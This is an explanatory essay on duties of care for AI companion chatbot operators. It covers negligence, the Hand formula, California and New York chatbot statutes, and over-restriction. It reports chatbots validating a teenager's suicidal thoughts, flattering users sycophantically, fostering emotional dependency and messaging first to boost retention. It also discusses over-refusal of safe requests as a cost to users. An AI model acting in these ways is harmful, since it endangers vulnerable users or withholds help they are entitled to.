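# Duties of care for AI companion operators and the risk of over-restriction

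## Companion chatbots, the duty of care, and what over-restriction means

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. People talk to them as friends, romantic partners or confidants, and Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai all sell them. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users, whether or not that company built the underlying model. Since 2025, legislators have been working out what operators owe their users. More than 30 American states had taken up almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 by the end of July, and 16 states had passed one, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

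Many of these laws are based on a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable operator would have expected that kind of harm might happen. The debate is mostly about how to word the obligation, because a weak duty leaves some users in danger, while one that is too broad or vague may push operators to remove things that users valued and that did them no harm.

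The deaths of two teenagers prompted much of the legislation. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after a sustained romantic exchange with a Character.AI persona. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, in April 2025, after months of conversation in which, his parents allege, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. Both families sued, and California's legislators named their 2026 statute "Adam's Law" after Raine, as the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records.

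### What makes a chatbot a companion

A companion chatbot usually runs on the same kind of large language model as a general assistant. Operators turn the model into a companion by adding features, and *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the typical ones. Operators create a persona by retraining the model or by giving it standing instructions that set its name, temperament and way of talking. Memory comes from software that saves personal details and later feeds them back to the model, so the chatbot can ask on Tuesday about Monday's job interview. Expressions of affection make the exchange feel mutual. Many products also send messages unprompted, so contact no longer depends on the user opening the app.

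None of this depends on deceiving users. Fraser and colleagues cite research in which users become attached even though they know they are talking to software.

General assistants now also serve as companions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Gemini use the first person and emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic (they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests). Surveys suggest that most emotional use of AI involves these general assistants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 British participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026)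 reports that 31% of regular users of language models used them for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority used companion apps such as Replika. These survey categories are broader than companionship. The Oxford one, for example, includes asking for help with a decision.

JCOTS concludes that for policy purposes there is no meaningful distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying model and design features, regardless of marketing. That seems right about harm, since Raine was using a general assistant. But treating the two alike also means that over-restriction could do more damage, because a restriction written for Replika, which does little besides companionship, would also affect homework, translation and job applications if applied to ChatGPT.

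### Two definitions, and where ChatGPT falls

How far a duty extends therefore depends on the definition, and the two earliest American statutes on companion chatbots differ on exactly this point.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. This definition depends on what a system can do, but the law exempts a bot that is "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. It also exempts most video game characters and simple voice-activated speakers.

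New York's 2025 law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), is narrower because of both its definition and its exemptions. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted emotion-based questions, and keeping up an ongoing dialogue on personal matters. Because "and" joins these three conditions, a system that never asks an unprompted emotional question would seem to fall outside the law. The law also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance.

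ChatGPT does not qualify for California's exemption, because people do not use it only for productivity. Fraser and colleagues read the statute this way, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise advises that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether the statute covers it. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of SB 243 contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with platforms that operators market as companions, but the committee analysis of July 2026 states that both "can also be companion chatbots". OpenAI (2026) does not seem to contest this classification. In its August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, it supported SB 1119, the 2026 statute that builds on the same definition, and presented the teenage version of ChatGPT as the sort of product the bill would govern.

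In New York the answer is unclear. OpenAI could cite that same letter's figure that, in a typical week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users go to it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. Fraser and colleagues, however, cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that ChatGPT may "act like a friend". Both facts bear on what the product is *primarily* for, which is irrelevant under California's wording. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* treats the two statutes as regulating substantially the same systems. That is true for Replika, but the exemptions do not support it for general assistants.

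New York has since closed most of the gap for minors. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative system with a language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts research and assistance tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, and ChatGPT plainly can. The 2025 law keeps its own definition, so one New York statute may cover ChatGPT while the other does not.

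### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

A duty of care can come from a statute or from negligence law, the older, judge-made law under which people sue over harm caused by carelessness. SB 243 expressly preserves other legal duties, so an operator that complies with it can still face a negligence claim.

A claimant in negligence has to prove four elements. Suppose an operator's own tests show that its chatbot stops offering crisis help once a conversation gets very long, but the operator releases the chatbot anyway. A 15-year-old who has been writing about suicide for weeks injures herself after one of these conversations.

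- **Duty.** The operator owed this user reasonable care.
- **Breach.** It fell short of that care, here by ignoring its own test results.
- **Causation.** She would not have been injured without the failure, and the injury was a foreseeable result of it.
- **Damage.** She suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Physical injury qualifies; distress alone often does not.

The second element leaves open how much care is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

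B < P × L.

No precaution removes a risk entirely, so in practice P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Scale matters on both sides of the formula. Chatbots have so many users that even a tiny probability of harm means some people will be harmed, which favors more precaution. Fraser and colleagues, working from OpenAI's figures, put suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT at more than a million a week. Any precaution that acts on those conversations could also act wrongly in each of them. The burden of precaution, B, should therefore include what users lose as well as what the operator spends.

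Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter that ends every conversation touching on self-harm would prevent one serious injury a year, which a court would value at $10 million, and that the filter costs $1 million a year to run. B is far below P × L, so an operator without the filter is negligent. Now suppose that the filter also ends 200,000 conversations a year in which nobody was in danger, such as a widow talking about her husband's death or a student working on an essay about *Hamlet*. If each conversation was worth $60 to the person who lost it, B rises to $13 million and the duty of care no longer requires the filter. At $20 each, B is $5 million and the filter is required again. The result depends on the value of the lost conversations, which operators do not normally measure.

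Courts can take such losses into account. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, weighs a risk against the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. But the operator is more likely to be held liable for the girl's injury than for the widow's loss, because in practice only the girl can sue.

### Rules and standards

Legislators can do some of the balancing in advance instead of leaving it all to a court. Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which specifies beforehand what a person must do (drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour), and a standard, which sets an aim and leaves a judge or jury to decide later whether the person's conduct met it (drive with reasonable care).

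New York's 2025 law contains both a duty that is easy to check and one that requires judgment. The notice provision, in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both when an interaction begins and at least every three hours as it continues. Compliance can be checked by timing the notices. The crisis provision, in Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026), requires a protocol to take "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation, so someone has to judge whether an operator's efforts were reasonable.

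A specific rule tells operators what they must do, but following it may not prevent the harm it was meant to address. If people grow attached to chatbots while knowing what they are, reminding them on schedule that they are talking to a chatbot may change little, even though the operator has complied in full. A general standard can cover harms that nobody had thought of when the legislature voted, but operators must guess how a court will apply it years later.

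Much of the drafting in this field falls between clear rules and standards that require judgment. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, which looks like a rule, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the statute defines neither the methods nor suicidal ideation. New York's 2026 law flatly bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with a minor, but someone will still have to decide when encouragement becomes flattery.

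### Forms of over-restriction

Over-restriction means limits on a chatbot whose burden on users outweighs the harm they prevent. In terms of the Hand formula, an operator over-restricts when it takes a precaution whose burden (B) exceeds the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Each measure below can be justified or over-restrictive, depending on how its burden compares with the harm it prevents.

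The mildest restrictions affect a single reply. One is refusal, in which the chatbot declines a request. Refusing a request it could have answered safely is called over-refusal. Another is the scripted crisis referral, a prepared message with a hotline number. SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation, but it doesn't require the conversation to stop there, and a referral that accompanies a real answer is a much smaller loss to the user than one that replaces it. Both measures depend on detection. A false positive is a safe conversation that the system treats as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it treats as safe. Tuning a given detector to produce fewer of one generally produces more of the other.

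Removing features and cutting off sessions changes the product for everyone in a group, including users who show no sign of risk. SB 1119 requires such restrictions for minors by default from July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, the default settings switch off memory across conversations and limit single sessions to one hour and total use to two hours a day, unless a parent changes them. Taking a feature away from people who already rely on it can itself do harm. Fraser and colleagues note that users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's simulated emotion and personality, and that something similar had happened at Replika.

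Excluding minors goes further. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after the Setzer lawsuit and others. A law can also lead operators to exclude minors without requiring it. Newsom vetoed a 2025 California bill that would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". SB 1119 is less strict, but it exempts operators from most of its requirements if they exclude children, which makes exclusion the easier way to comply. Exclusion also requires age assurance, a way to estimate or verify whether a user is a minor, which burdens adults who have to prove their age.

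An operator can also withdraw from a market altogether. Every user in that state or country then loses the service, including any it was helping. This loss is the hardest to observe because a withdrawn product produces no refusals to count.

There are four competing positions on the duty. Fraser and colleagues argue for a general, open-ended duty of care, because narrower obligations miss harms that build up slowly within a relationship and leave the operator's power over its users intact. New York's 2026 law reflects the view that legislators should name the dangerous features and ban them for minors. SB 1119 represents a duty to assess the risks, take reasonable measures against them and document both. The opposing view is that broad or vague duties will make operators censor, refuse and withdraw more than safety requires. The Business Council of New York State came close to this view when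 it objected that the New York bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

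## The case for a general duty of care

People who want a general, open-ended duty usually start from a kind of harm that narrower rules seem to miss. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people.

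A fuller, invented case helps show what each kind of rule would cover. Tom is 19 and has just moved to a new city for university. In September he tells a companion chatbot that he eats lunch alone, and the next day it asks how lunch went. In October it starts messaging him first in the evenings. By November he talks to it for three hours a day, mostly after midnight. When he complains about his flatmates, it tells him that his feelings make sense and that he can always come to it. In December he says he would rather stay in and talk than go to a party, and it replies that it would love that. By February he has stopped going to lectures and can't sleep without talking to it first.

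A content filter would flag nothing here. The crisis protocols that California and New York require don't apply, because Tom never mentions suicide or self-harm. He already knows what's in the notice New York requires every three hours. If he were 15, SB 1119's default limits on memory and session length would cover some of this, and New York's ban on flattering minors might too, but he is an adult.

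Under a general duty, a court or regulator could look at all five months together and decide whether a reasonable operator would have noticed and done something. The operator knew how long Tom talked, at what hours, and how often the chatbot had written first, a feature the operator had chosen to build.

### Locks and blocks, relationships and accountability

Fraser and colleagues argue for a general duty of care after finding the alternatives incomplete. They compare Australia's online safety code, the 2025 laws of California and New York, and OpenAI's safety policies, and sort their measures into three kinds.

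"Locks and blocks" limit what users are exposed to. Locks are age gates, and blocks stop a chatbot from producing harmful content such as encouragement of suicide. Fraser and colleagues support both, but think they depend too much on fixed categories. Age gates define vulnerability by group, but it also depends on a person's mental health, isolation and access to support, all of which change. Content blocks screen each output separately, so they cannot address a case like Tom's.

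Relational measures act on the relationship between user and chatbot. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human are the weakest of these measures. Fraser and colleagues find the most developed version in OpenAI's policies, which treat emotional reliance on the chatbot as a risk in its own right. OpenAI's systems move users to a less emotive model when they detect severe distress, and the company can alert the parents of a child in acute distress. But OpenAI admits it can't yet detect distress reliably, and nobody outside the company can see how well the measures work or enforce them.

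AI models seem to be worst at detecting distress when it emerges gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested six models on the same five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, presented either in one message or scattered through a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. Four of the models met the standards of experienced mental health support workers in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were scattered. Two Claude models met those standards in 59–87% of conversations with scattered signs. The gap between models matters legally because an operator will struggle to argue that a precaution is unreasonable if a competitor already takes it.

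California holds operators accountable by requiring them to publish their crisis protocols and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and by letting injured users sue. But lawsuits are expensive and stressful, and they come after the harm. Australia's code goes furthest, with complaint systems, annual reports and mandatory safety staff, but even there compliance can become a formality.

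### Power over intimacy

Fraser and colleagues want regulators to combine all three kinds of measure. But they think this would still produce separate obligations, each aimed at an already identified risk, and leave the source of the risks, the operator's power, in place. Operators decide how affectionate a chatbot is, what it remembers and whether it stays available. They profit when users become attached, while users, families and public services bear the harms.

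Interviews with users give this some support. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, spoke to 20 long-term users of AI companions and concluded that those with less control bear more responsibility: platforms decide whether the relationship continues, and users deal with the consequences when it changes. Users complained that safety mechanisms stigmatised the people they were supposed to protect, and they rejected both prohibition and deregulation. Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences and views are.

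Fraser and colleagues then appeal to the principle that those who benefit from the reliance of less powerful people owe those people something in return. They find this principle across tort, employment, consumer and public law. They propose a positive duty for companion operators to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The duty would cover adults as well as children. Specific rules for known risks would stay, but an operator could follow all of them and still breach the duty.

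The argument makes a good case that operators owe their users something, but it's less clear that it supports this duty in particular. If the problem is operators' power, a rule that let Tom take his companion's memory and persona to a rival company would reduce that power more directly than a duty to use it considerately. Fraser and colleagues also only sketch the duty, leaving the full theory to later work.

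The duty might also help users who lose features they rely on, as happened at OpenAI and Replika. Rules about content do little for these users. Fraser and colleagues say that operators should introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, and a general duty could require this. Courts might not apply the duty this way, since distress alone often doesn't count as damage.

### Care ethics and the limits of product law

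Hong Wu, of Oxford's law faculty, uses moral philosophy to reach a related conclusion about the European Union. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that the EU's rules rest on individual rights and product safety, and that neither suits harms that grow within a relationship. Tom's case shows why. Rights mostly protect people against intrusions, but Tom invited all of it. He also became vulnerable through using the chatbot, while the law tends to treat vulnerability as a fixed trait. Product law is built around what a company puts on the market, but a relationship needs attention for as long as it lasts.

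Wu's alternative draws on care ethics, a moral theory that starts from relationships and dependence rather than from universal rules or total welfare, as rival theories do. The psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings developed it in the 1980s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* recounts Gilligan's best-known example, in which two children consider whether a man should steal an overpriced drug to save his wife. Jake treats the question as a kind of calculation, in which the right to life outweighs the right to property. Amy worries about what would happen to the wife if her husband went to prison, and thinks the druggist would help if someone explained the situation.

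The political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into attentiveness to a need, willingness to take responsibility for it, competence in meeting it, and responsiveness to how the person receiving care sees things. An operator that shows a hotline script whenever a user types "suicide" is somewhat attentive but not at all responsive. Care ethics therefore does not support restriction as a general rule.

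To explain why a company would owe care to a customer, Wu relies on Chadha-Sridhar (2026), who argues in *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?* that everyone has a standing duty to meet other people's compelling needs when the burden is reasonable. The duty is dormant until a particular relationship of dependence activates it. Coming across a bleeding stranger on an empty road activates it, even though the passer-by has promised nothing. Social roles can also activate it, which is why a parent has to feed their child even if a richer neighbour could do so more easily. In Tom's case, the need has arguably become compelling by February, a gentler design would be a small burden, and Tom depends on the operator in that nobody else controls the chatbot. Wu likewise holds that users' serious need triggers the duty, which falls mainly on the operator.

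A duty to care for a dependent person is quite different from a duty not to sell a defective product. A kettle manufacturer owes every buyer a safe kettle, but it doesn't have to monitor how each buyer is doing. Someone responsible for a dependent person has to pay attention to them, adjust as their needs change, and avoid leaving abruptly. The law professor Clare Huntington wants to bring the two duties closer together. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* explains her argument that product liability should take account of the ongoing emotional relationship, with principles of vulnerability and care adapted from family law.

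The gap in EU law may be narrower than Wu suggests. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and medically recognised psychological injury. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would protect minors but not adults like Tom. Roeingh reports that it would require companions and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Operators would have to assess risks before release and, unless they are very small, keep monitoring afterwards.

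There is also some doubt about whether operators provide care at all. The philosopher Diemut Bubeck defines care as meeting, face to face, needs that people can't meet themselves, and calls other ways of meeting needs service. An adult who enjoys talking to Replika after work is receiving a service in this sense. So the moral argument looks strong for users in serious trouble and weak for most others. Wu seems to accept this by making serious need the trigger for the duty. Wu's legal proposal is correspondingly limited, in that the duty would guide the interpretation of existing fundamental rights and open-ended safety standards.

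### Care and loyalty

Fraser and colleagues add that operators should act in users' best interests. This goes beyond a duty to act carefully and amounts to what lawyers call a duty of loyalty, which requires putting the other person's interests first. Trustees and lawyers owe both duties. Tech Policy Press has backed a suggestion by the law professor Gaia Bernstein that policymakers consider a duty of loyalty for AI companion providers.

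Unprompted messages illustrate the difference between negligence and breach of loyalty. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A user suing for negligence would have to prove that the messages caused foreseeable harm, while a user suing for breach of loyalty might only have to prove that Meta put retention ahead of the user's interests.

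A duty of loyalty could also protect users against defensive restriction. Suppose an operator ends every conversation about bereavement because its lawyers worry about liability. Hardly anyone will sue over a lost conversation, so a duty of care gives the operator little reason to change this policy. A duty of loyalty would give it a stronger reason, because the operator is abandoning grieving users to protect itself.

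Every subscription business gains when customers come back, so a strict duty of loyalty might rule out a memory feature that users happily pay for. Someone would also have to decide what is in a user's best interests, even when the user insists that they are fine.

### Statutory duties in Britain and the United States

A legislature that writes a duty of care for a particular industry can set out who owes it, which harms it covers and who enforces it. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is the best-known example for online services. It requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content or, on services children are likely to use, content harmful to children, and then to take proportionate measures. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and the Act treats a platform that adopts their measures as having complied. This gives platforms a safe harbour, a rule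 that protects an operator from liability if it has taken specified steps. Fraser and colleagues regard the Act as a warning because Britain set out to create a broad duty, came under pressure to make it certain, and ended up with fairly specific rules.

The Act also has a gap for general assistants. Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users encounter one another's content, and a private conversation with a chatbot involves neither. Peart and colleagues note that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions. If Parliament closes the gap, they add, operators would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. That would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't help Tom. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* is similarly critical of British law as a whole, using scenarios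 such as a wellbeing assistant that seems emotionally attuned but misses a user's decline.

The duty of care has divided the two chambers of the US Congress. The Kids Online Safety Act, as senators introduced it in 2025, would require platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 but left the duty out (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously sent its version to the floor on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

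Even if the Senate's version prevails, it may not cover chatbots. The 2025 text defines an online platform as a service that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, which seems to exclude private conversations with an assistant, much as in Britain. On 23 June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a bill specifically for chatbot providers. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework that responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. At the end of November, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that there was still no federal law specifically requiring chatbot companies to test for, or guard against, harm to children.

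Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a narrower duty than Fraser and colleagues do, and one that is easier to picture as a statute. Developers and operators would have to take precautions in design, development and operation against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. They would demonstrate reasonable care by running safety evaluations focused on minors and publishing the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and notes that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites an October 2026 rating by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. The group says OpenAI could likely have caught this problem before release if the law had imposed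 a duty of care and required risk assessments.

That is speculative, because a company can test conscientiously and still choose the wrong tests. Publication seems the more valuable requirement, since outsiders could then see, for instance, that an operator had tested only single messages. The emphasis on testing before release also makes sense because a right to sue is little use against a company with no money, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

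### The vagueness objection

Operators can object that under an open-ended standard they can't predict what a court will require, and a cautious company may respond by restricting anything that could lead to a lawsuit.

Fraser and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that courts have long experience with the concept of reasonableness, and that regulators could work with the industry on guidance that improves as evidence comes in. They accept some uncertainty in exchange for a duty that can adapt to new harms. California's legislators wrote a crisis protocol around suicide and self-harm because those were the cases in front of them. The protocol doesn't cover Tom's decline, and the next serious problem may come from a feature that nobody has built yet.

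An open standard also lets an operator justify a proportionate choice that a fixed rule might forbid. For example, because memory can deepen attachment, the KIDS Act would by default stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations. But Roeingh points out that a child may have disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before, and a chatbot without access to that conversation could miss vital context. The drafters anticipated this problem and included an exception for safety. Under a general duty they would not have needed to, because the operator could keep the memory, record its reasons and defend them. More specific rules can also still be vague. The KIDS Act would require operators to predict where attachment becomes dependency, a boundary Roeingh finds "anything but clear".

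In Tom's case, a frightened operator might close his account. A more proportionate response would be to let him keep talking to the chatbot, but stop its unprompted messages and have it encourage him to go to the party. The operator could reasonably argue that cutting him off in February would have made things worse. But the operator could notice the pattern only by tracking changes in every user's private conversations over months, and that loss of privacy counts as part of the burden in the Hand formula.

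This reply is more convincing about what the law would permit than about what operators would do. An operator may get to justify its choice only after years of litigation, before a jury that sees the injured user but none of the people the choice helped. Fraser and colleagues also reject the measure that would reassure operators most, a safe harbour for those who follow the guidance.

The same duty would therefore probably cause less over-restriction if a regulator enforced it than if private plaintiffs did. A regulator can tell an operator in advance what it expects, and can consider all of the operator's users at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes its proposed duty more predictable by limiting it to minors and tying it to published tests. But it also wants "a clear path to accountability in the courts", where the pressure to restrict is likely to be greatest.

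## The case for banning listed features

A legislature can spare operators some of this guesswork by deciding in advance what a chatbot may not do with a minor. New York did this in S9051B, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. It names twelve kinds of unsafe feature, and an operator that gives one to a child breaks the law even if the child is not harmed.

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with New York Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. Bloomberg Government reported that the Assembly passed it unanimously. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, counted more than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners among the bill's supporters.

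### Why supporters prefer a list

The main attraction of banning listed features is that nobody has to prove harm. In a negligence case, lawyers can argue for years about whether a chatbot caused a teenager's injury. Under S9051B, the attorney general mostly needs to prove what the chatbot did, and the operator's own logs will often show that. The attorney general can also sue an operator that "is about to" break the law, before any child has used the feature.

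Suppose Tom, the lonely student from the previous section, is 15. S9051B seems to prohibit the chatbot from asking him in September how lunch went, because the question uses something personal he disclosed in an earlier session. Later the chatbot tells him that he can always come to it, which implies a relationship, and that it would love him to stay in, which implies feelings. The operator would be in breach about five months before Tom stopped going to lessons. So a list can catch harm that builds up slowly, as long as the legislature has correctly identified the features that lead to it.

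Supporters also like that a ban stops operators from using their procedures as a defence. California's SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures", so a company there can defend itself with its risk assessments and audits. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that New York offers no comparable defence. A written policy against flattering children is weak evidence of what the chatbot told a particular child. The law firm Fox Rothschild also regards the prohibition as the main difference between New York's law and other states' companion laws.

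The third argument is that if particular design features cause the harm, it makes sense to remove them and leave the rest of the product alone. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet on an earlier version of the bill, argues that chatbots simulate intimacy through emotional mirroring and constant validation and availability, and that the resulting attachment can displace real relationships. The sponsor's memo, which Brinsa describes, gives the example of chatbots that feign sadness when a young user tries to leave.

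This is also why the law covers general assistants. According to Common Sense Media, more young people use them than use companions, and a child who starts with homework and drifts into personal matters is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

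The evidence for the list is weaker than the support for it. Common Sense Media relies heavily on its 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 72% had tried AI companions, 52% used them at least a few times a month, and about a third found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), notes that this measures use, not causation. The survey therefore can't show that memory or expressed opinions do damage. Gonzalez's answer, in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, was that the longer legislators wait, the more children remain open to exploitation. That is a good reason to ban a feature nobody would miss, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets, but a weaker reason to ban one that many children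 find useful.

### What the New York law prohibits

The final text is New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). It applies to chatbots that people use while physically in New York, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. Besides single-purpose research and technical tools, it exempts customer service bots that can't respond on other subjects and systems that a business uses internally. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

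1. suggest that it is a real or fictional person or character that is human, alive or experiences human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. present output as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
4. engage in flattery or sycophancy;
5. raise the subject of the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
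6. use health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session;
7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any further way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
9. encourage or help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, or with the illegal use or abuse of drugs and alcohol;
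10. encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from people, or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. pursue engagement in ways that override its own safety guardrails;
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Most of the dispute is about the first eight items, which target the relationship itself. Hardly anyone defends the conduct in the last four. The test for deception is strict, because it covers conduct that might deceive even "credulous and unthinking minors".

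The age rules also affect adults. An operator may provide a restricted feature only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't one. Anyone whose age hasn't been checked therefore gets the child's version. Until detailed regulations are in force, operators must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. They can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They may use the information only to determine age, and must normally delete it immediately afterwards.

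An operator that removes the restricted features for everyone in New York doesn't have to check anyone's age, although news reports often describe the requirement as a duty to verify every user's age. Removing the features may well be the cheapest way for a homework app to comply, but it would leave adult users with a chatbot that can't remember that they have diabetes.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order an operator to stop the violation, pay damages, hand over profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. Operators can't use their terms of service to make users waive liability, and a court can hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. The attorney general must run a website for public complaints and may issue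 rules.

Gonzalez's original bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), was tougher on enforcement. It would have let injured users sue, and courts would have presumed that a chatbot contributed to any harm it had encouraged unless the company proved otherwise. The final version drops both provisions. That probably lowers the risk of over-restriction, because the attorney general can ignore trivial breaches that a plaintiff's lawyer would pursue. But operators have less time to prepare. The original allowed them 180 days after the bill became law, while the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, 65 days after Hochul signed it. LaCasse (2026), in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, calls this a short turnaround.

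### Three hard cases

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI policy, has doubts about whether this list is easier to follow than a general duty, as a list ought to be. Justine Gluck, an analyst there, told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa recounts three situations the group uses to test the text.

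The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a chatbot is offering encouragement or prohibited flattery when it tells a child who has confided in it, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The larger problem may be that the reply expresses pride, since the law prohibits suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions. An operator could fix that by having the chatbot reply, "Telling someone about this took courage." This claims no feelings, and it may make the child more willing to tell a parent, which is what the legislature wants. But it is still praise, and since the law doesn't define flattery, it might still be prohibited.

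The bill's original wording would have made this case easier. It prohibited flattery or sycophancy only when the output put it ahead of the user's safety, so the reworded reply would have been fine. It also banned chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves, which would have ruled out the first reply without any discussion of pride. The pronoun rule was clear but would have done little for safety. Legislators dropped it without a replacement, and also removed the qualification that made the flattery rule manageable.

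The rule on opinions has a similar problem. If a student asks whether an essay is any good, "I think the second paragraph is weak" looks like a personal opinion, but "The second paragraph is weak" probably doesn't. Operators can train a chatbot to use the latter wording, but it's hard to see what the student gains.

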